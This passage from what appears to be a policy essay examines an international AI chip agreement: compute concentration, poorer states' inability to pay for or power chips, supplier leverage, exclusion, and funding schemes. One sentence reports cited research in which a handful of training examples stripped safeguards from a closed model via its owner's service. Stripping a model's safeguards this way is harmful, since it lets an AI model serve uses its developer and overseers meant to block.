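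Selling only older chips would limit the military gain less than it seems to, because a buyer can make up much of the difference in speed by using more of them. A cap on the total compute delivered would be more reliable. The January rule instead tied China's maximum to American purchases, so that maximum would rise whenever American customers bought more.

A ceiling on training that also covered military models would address the fear more directly, but inspectors would need access to military data centres, which neither government has offered. If a more modest agreement left those sites closed, Washington would have to judge whether the limits on civilian AI were worth the military risk of the chips it sold. Beijing would have to judge whether access to American chips was worth more than ending its dependence on them sooner.

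## Who is left out, and who sets the terms?

Most governments will never face China's choice, because they have no frontier developers and few chips. They could still lose out under a chip agreement, in any of three ways:

- Suppliers refuse to sell them chips. Russia, Iran and North Korea are in this position, and so is China for the newest chips.
- Suppliers would sell to them, but they cannot pay for the chips or for the electricity to run them.
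- They join and may buy chips, but have no say over the rules.

A poor state that joins may lack both a vote on the rules and enough electricity to run the chips. These problems need different remedies, because a state that gains a vote would still need funding for power stations.

### How many countries host AI compute?

*AI Compute Sovereignty* (2025), by Zoe Hawkins, Vili Lehdonvirta and Boxi Wu of the University of Oxford, contains the best-known count of countries that host AI compute. According to ITPro's *So much for data sovereignty*, it found AI compute in the public cloud data centres of 33 countries. Twenty-four of them had compute suitable for training models, and the other nine had compute that could only run them. Brazil was the only South American country on the list, and South Africa the only African one. The Decoder's *African and South American countries are almost entirely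 excluded from global AI* gives the total as 32, and reports that more than 150 countries have virtually none of the compute needed to train modern models.

Even the countries on the list often do not control the chips they host. American companies run 87 of the 132 hubs in the study, Chinese companies run 39, and European companies run six. The United States and China host 48 of the hubs, so American and Chinese companies run at least 78 of the other 84.

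The count records where chips are but not how many, so a country with a few hundred counts the same as one with a million. It also excludes government supercomputers, so Kazakhstan's two would not appear. OECD's *The geography of AI compute* describes a similar method, which checks what large cloud providers offer in each location. The list has probably grown somewhat since the count was made. S&P Global (2026) reports that six large providers opened 15 cloud regions in 2025, including some in Chile, Mexico, Indonesia, Malaysia and Thailand, though a new region does not necessarily have AI chips. Nobody appears to have published a newer total.

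Measures of capacity show much greater concentration. *AI climate trajectories shaped by growth, power choices and decarbonization* (Xie, Bistline and colleagues, 2026) estimates from public records that the United States had 67 percent of the world's AI data-centre capacity in 2024, measured in electrical power, and projects that the ten largest national markets will have 93 percent in 2030. The World Bank found that middle-income countries other than China and India had only 1 percent of the capacity of the world's 500 fastest supercomputers in June 2025, although they have 48 percent of the world's people and 15 percent of its output.

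### Why permission to buy changes little

A basic AI service for 10 million people needs about 1,200 chips. At $25,000 each, the price assumed for the H200 in the last section, the chips would cost $30 million, or $3 a person, which many poor countries could afford. Giving all 10 million people AI agents would take about 120,000 chips and cost $3 billion, or $300 a person, not counting buildings or electricity. Average income in a low-income country is at most $1,145 a year, so the chips alone would cost more than a quarter of that. Lifting the 2025 quota of 50,000 chips did little for such a country, because it could not have afforded that many.

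Electricity may be harder to get than money. The Carnegie Endowment's *The Compute Coalition* finds that how quickly a data centre can get power matters more than energy prices or tax incentives. The 120,000 chips would draw roughly 120 megawatts. Xie and colleagues note that new transmission lines can take four to eight years to build even in advanced economies, so if a state bought chips before securing power, they might be outdated by the time it could run them.

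Africa has only about 256 data centres of all kinds, fewer than half as many as the United Kingdom, according to *Mapping the Artificial Intelligence Divide in Africa* (2026). Blackouts happen daily in much of West and Central Africa, and large technology companies often choose where to build based on whether power is dependable. TechRepublic's *Global Divide* describes a $500 million plan for five data centres on the continent. Spending all of that money on chips would buy only 20,000.

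Under the joining condition, chip access is a weaker incentive for a state that may be unable to pay for and power the chips it is allowed to buy. Suppose the chance that it can do both is only 10 percent. It then gets working chips with probability 0.1 × p as a member and 0.1 × (1 − q) as an outsider. In the first example of that condition, the value of better access falls from 7 to 0.7 while the burden of the commitments stays at 3, so the state has no reason to join for the chips, however reliable the supplier is.

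Countries can do useful AI work with fewer or older chips. *The Feasibility of Training Sovereign Language Models in the Global South* (2025) concludes that Brazil and Mexico could train large, usable models below the frontier by accepting longer training times, partly on older chips bought second-hand. Running models is also getting cheaper. Gomes cites a Stanford estimate that the cost of using a model as good as GPT-3.5, OpenAI's leading system in 2022, fell more than 280-fold in the two years to October 2024. Poorer countries may therefore get access fairly soon to models as good as earlier leading systems. But *The Global Majority in International AI Governance* (2026) reports that only 27 percent of people in low-income countries have internet access, and cheaper models don't help those without it.

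### What can the stronger side do?

A supplier without competitors can ask for anything the buyer values less than the chips, including concessions unrelated to safety, such as the investment terms in the Gulf deals. *Options and Motivations for International AI Benefit Sharing* (Dennis, Manning et al., 2025), a report from the Centre for the Governance of AI, mentions other possible conditions, such as a ban on developing competing models or a duty to use the supplier's cloud. It cites the Clean Development Mechanism, a scheme under the Kyoto climate treaty, in which restrictive intellectual property clauses made it harder for recipients to adapt green technology to local needs.

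These demands also limit the safety terms a state will accept. If a state gains 7 units of benefit from better access and loses 5 through political concessions, it will accept inspections only if they reduce that benefit by less than 2.

A supplier can demand more once a state depends on its chips. Suppose losing access would do a state 7 units of harm when it joins, but 12 units three years later, after its hospitals and tax offices have built services around the chips. The supplier can then demand concessions worth up to 5 units more than at the start. Dennis and colleagues warn that a broken promise can leave a recipient more vulnerable than before it received any help.

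A US order in June 2026 shows how suddenly access can end. The Commerce Department told the AI company Anthropic to bar all foreign nationals from two models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, three days after Fable 5's release, according to The Next Web's *US order to block foreign access to Anthropic's top models*. SiliconANGLE's *White House forces Anthropic to disable new frontier models* (2026) reports that the order covered citizens of allied states and Anthropic's own foreign employees. Anthropic could not easily sort users by nationality, so it switched both models off for everyone. It called the order a misunderstanding and said it was working to restore access.

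The harm was probably limited, because few customers could have come to rely on Fable 5 in three days and Anthropic's other models stayed available. But nothing in the episode suggests that a foreign ministry would have had more warning if it had used such a model for years.

Politics can also distort compliance findings without anyone falsifying evidence. In the earlier example of 1,000 data centres, a first check raised about 59 alarms, of which nine were correct. Suppose half of the flagged sites are in states friendly to the main supplier, and inspectors follow up only the other half. They would catch four or five of the nine violators, and every finding could be accurate. A punished state could object only that nobody had investigated the other sites, and it would have no evidence about them. A powerful sponsor can matter a great deal, as when India obtained an exemption from nuclear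 trade rules and Pakistan sought a similar one without success.

A government that joins an arrangement only to get chips will tend to do as little as it can. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues, 2026) surveys rules on risk assessment, model evaluation, prohibited uses and incident reporting. Sixteen of the twenty jurisdictions had provisions in at least three of these areas, but only 22 percent of the provisions were legally binding. Outside the European Union, none legally required model developers to have their systems evaluated. Nobody had offered these governments chips in exchange for the rules, so the study cannot show that such pressure produces empty laws, but it does show that governments can adopt rules in most of these areas while making few of them binding.

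Governments may put even less effort into enforcing rules they had no part in writing. Dennis and colleagues cite a UN review of seven recent international AI initiatives. Only the Group of Seven countries, with 9 percent of the world's population, took part in all of them, and 118 countries took part in none. Schwab and colleagues describe a similar pattern in the Council of Europe's AI treaty. Eleven states from outside the Council helped negotiate it, but none were from Africa, South Asia, Southeast Asia or the East Asian mainland. Cameroon and Ghana became observers on the committee responsible for the treaty only after it had finished the text.

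States that cannot get approved chips or models will turn to open models, foreign providers or smuggled hardware. According to Gomes, American authorities broke up one smuggling network that had moved at least $160 million worth of Nvidia chips in about seven months. Gomes also cites a survey in which 69 percent of 302 cybersecurity leaders knew or suspected that staff were using forbidden AI tools. The survey is weaker evidence, because an employee who ignores a company rule takes a much smaller risk than a government that defies a supplier.

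Such a shift makes users harder to watch but does not always make them more dangerous. A state that runs a downloaded model on a few hundred chips escapes most supervision, but it cannot train a frontier model on them. The larger danger is that somebody removes the safeguards from a capable open model. In research that Gomes cites, ten training examples and less than 20 cents were enough to weaken the safeguards of even a closed model through its owner's service. The owner of a closed model can at least close the user's account, but nobody can cut off access to a downloaded copy.

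### Does somebody have to be excluded?

A defender of strict rules can reply that chips must be withheld from states outside the agreement, since states that can get chips without joining have no reason to join for them.

The threat of exclusion can give states a reason to join, but it justifies refusing a particular state only if that state could get chips by changing its conduct. Suppliers would probably go on refusing Russia for reasons unrelated to AI, even if it accepted every safety rule. The refusal may still be wise, because it keeps computing power from a hostile army, but it gives Russia no reason to regulate AI. A threat that works also leaves few states outside. Every member of the United Nations eventually joined the Montreal Protocol, so its ban on trade with non-members ended up applying to almost no one.

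The reply fails completely for states too poor to use chips. Their exclusion puts no pressure on anyone, because joining would not end it. Helping these states use chips would serve both fairness and enforcement. If outside help raised from 10 to 80 percent the chance that such a state could pay for and power its chips, better access would be worth 5.6 to it instead of 0.7, enough to outweigh commitments with a burden of 3.

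Exclusion is also less useful when the excluded states can buy chips elsewhere. For now, Huawei has too few chips to equip many large data centres abroad. But a coalition that refused dozens of states, rather than only a few, would give the company a ready market as its output grew.

### Fairer rules that still bite

Suppliers and buyers could share control of compliance findings. Suppose the suppliers choose one assessor, the buyers choose another, and both sides agree on a third. Each assessor judges correctly 90 percent of the time, and their errors are independent. A majority vote would punish about 97 percent of violators and 3 percent of innocent states, while a single assessor would punish 90 percent of violators and 10 percent of innocent states. Majority voting would also catch more violators than the shared off-switch, which requires unanimity and so would let 27 percent of them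 escape.

Having assessors decide by majority strengthens the incentive, because it makes honest states less likely to fail the assessment and dishonest states more likely to. The gain depends on the assessors being independent, and it disappears if a supplier can ignore their decision, so suppliers would have to promise licences to states that pass.

Published criteria would also let a government work out before it signs whether it would qualify. Anthropic said in a statement that it received no specific details of the security concern when Washington ordered it to block foreigners (The Express Tribune, *Anthropic disables top-tier AI models after US order limiting foreign access*, 2026). A state that received an order without those details could not correct the problem or contest the evidence. Some evidence will come from spies and have to stay secret, but an appeal panel could examine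 it in private.

Enforcement would be weaker if every sanction had to wait for an appeal, so inspectors would still need the power to pause a suspicious job while the panel decides on any longer suspension. Cheaters could also use precise criteria to work out how much they can do without triggering a sanction, so some inspections would have to be unannounced.

An agreement could also scale its entry terms to each state's capabilities. A country with 1,200 chips would need more than two and a half years to complete a training run of 10²⁶ operations, even at the full speed assumed earlier. It could register its chips and accept a yearly count, then take on more duties if it bought more chips. If these lighter terms lowered the burden of its commitments from 3 to 0.5, even the state that values better access at only 0.7 would join.

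The duties should depend on the number of chips in the country, not on its income. Otherwise a foreign company could put a very large cluster in a poor member state and be subject only to the lighter rules meant for small clusters.

### What should members share?

None of these changes would pay for a data centre. Dennis and colleagues compare three ways to spread the benefits of AI: sharing the resources needed to build it, sharing access to finished systems, and sharing the money it earns. Resources help a country develop its own industry and models suited to local languages, but chips are of limited use without engineers, data and electricity. Access to finished systems spares a country the cost of development but gives it little control over them. Money is the most flexible because a government can spend it on clinics if the country needs those more than AI.

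The three also differ in what happens when somebody breaks a promise. Dennis and colleagues note that a provider can withdraw cloud access, while nobody can recall some AI capabilities once they have spread. The table below applies the same test to each kind of benefit:

| Benefit | If the recipient breaks its commitments | If the supplier breaks its promise |
|---|---|---|
| **Chips in the recipient's country** | It keeps them but gets no replacements | It can keep using them until they wear out |
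| **Rented computing power** | The provider closes the account | Training and services stop |
| **A model on the developer's servers** | The developer ends access | Services stop |
| **A downloadable model** | Nobody can take it back | The recipient keeps it |
| **Money** | Donors stop further payments | The recipient keeps what it has received |

Shared chips pose the greatest danger if the recipient defects. A state that received 5,000 chips and then expelled the inspectors could complete a run of 10²⁶ operations in under eight months. Dennis and colleagues add that sharing technology can narrow the gap between a leader and a follower, tempting the follower into a race it would otherwise have avoided.

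A supplier could let a university or a health service keep a few hundred chips whatever happened, because so few would be almost useless for a frontier training run. Larger allocations are safer in a shared computing centre abroad, for which Dennis and colleagues give the European physics laboratory CERN as a model. Members would apply for time on the machines, and no single recipient would hold them.

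### Guaranteed cloud access

Renting computing power would spare poorer members the cost of hardware that soon becomes outdated. A guaranteed yearly amount, which a provider could end only with six months' notice, could protect them from sudden changes in policy. Providers would still need the right to stop a forbidden training run immediately. Access would still work as an incentive, because a state that lost its case at a fair hearing would lose access six months later.

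The guarantee would depend on the providers' home governments, because an export order could override a contract. American and Chinese companies run about 95 percent of the hubs in the Oxford count. Brookings (2026) recommends "managed interdependence", in which a country uses several suppliers and adopts technical standards that let it move its work between them. Using two American providers would protect the country against one company's failure but not against an order from Washington. A European or Gulf provider might not protect it either, because that provider's chips would probably be subject to American licence conditions.

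Some governments will accept this dependence. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, points out that for countries behind the frontier, adopting AI quickly can matter more than controlling it. A health ministry that needs a diagnostic tool this year may be right to rent one, as long as its clinics can still work if the service stops.

### Who would pay?

By the earlier calculation, the chips needed to provide a basic AI service to a billion people would cost about $3 billion, and those needed to give everyone AI agents would cost about $300 billion. International aid could cover the first amount, but governments have offered far less. The American-led Partnership for Global Inclusivity on AI pledged $100 million in 2024, which would buy about 4,000 chips.

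Dennis and colleagues describe several possible sources of money. Companies could promise to give away part of any extraordinary profits, governments could tax AI profits and increase foreign aid, or a public fund could buy shares in AI companies and distribute the dividends. Voluntary promises look fragile. OpenAI initially capped its investors' returns but was reportedly planning to abandon the cap by the time their report appeared. Foreign aid has a poor record too, since only five of 31 rich donor countries exceeded the UN's aid target in 2023.

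Taxes on the use of AI would be steadier, but they would raise money mainly for countries that already have chips. *Token Taxes Can Mitigate AI's Economic Risks* (2026) argues that states with authority over the chips will benefit greatly from being able to set tax rates, and that other states will fall behind unless new usage-based taxes benefit both groups. A chip agreement could require its members to pay part of the revenue into a common fund.

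Ereli (2026), in *The Compute Hierarchy*, supports a proposal for an "AI Gavi", modelled on the alliance that finances vaccines for poor countries. Wiaterek and Snoeij (2025), in *The Politics of AI Benefit-Sharing*, are more doubtful. They write that poorer countries usually fail to get pandemic products in return for the genetic resources used in research. They expect AI benefit-sharing to reinforce the power of the United States and China unless other countries can make demands. India might be able to, because it is OpenAI's second-largest market. A small state would have to bargain as part of a regional group.

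A fund can also preserve the incentive to join. Suppose it raises a poor state's chance of being able to use chips from 10 to 80 percent. If only members can draw on the fund, better access is worth 7 to the state, the same as to a rich one. If outsiders can draw on it too, better access is still worth 5.6, as long as suppliers refuse to sell outsiders chips. Donors could therefore open the fund to outsiders and make only chip access conditional on membership.

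Electricity and internet connections are the easiest things to give without conditions, and Dennis and colleagues count them among the low-risk forms of sharing. Although a donor cannot take back a power line, a state needs more than that to train a forbidden model. The new infrastructure does let the state run chips it previously had no use for, so a later offer of chips gives it more reason to keep its commitments.
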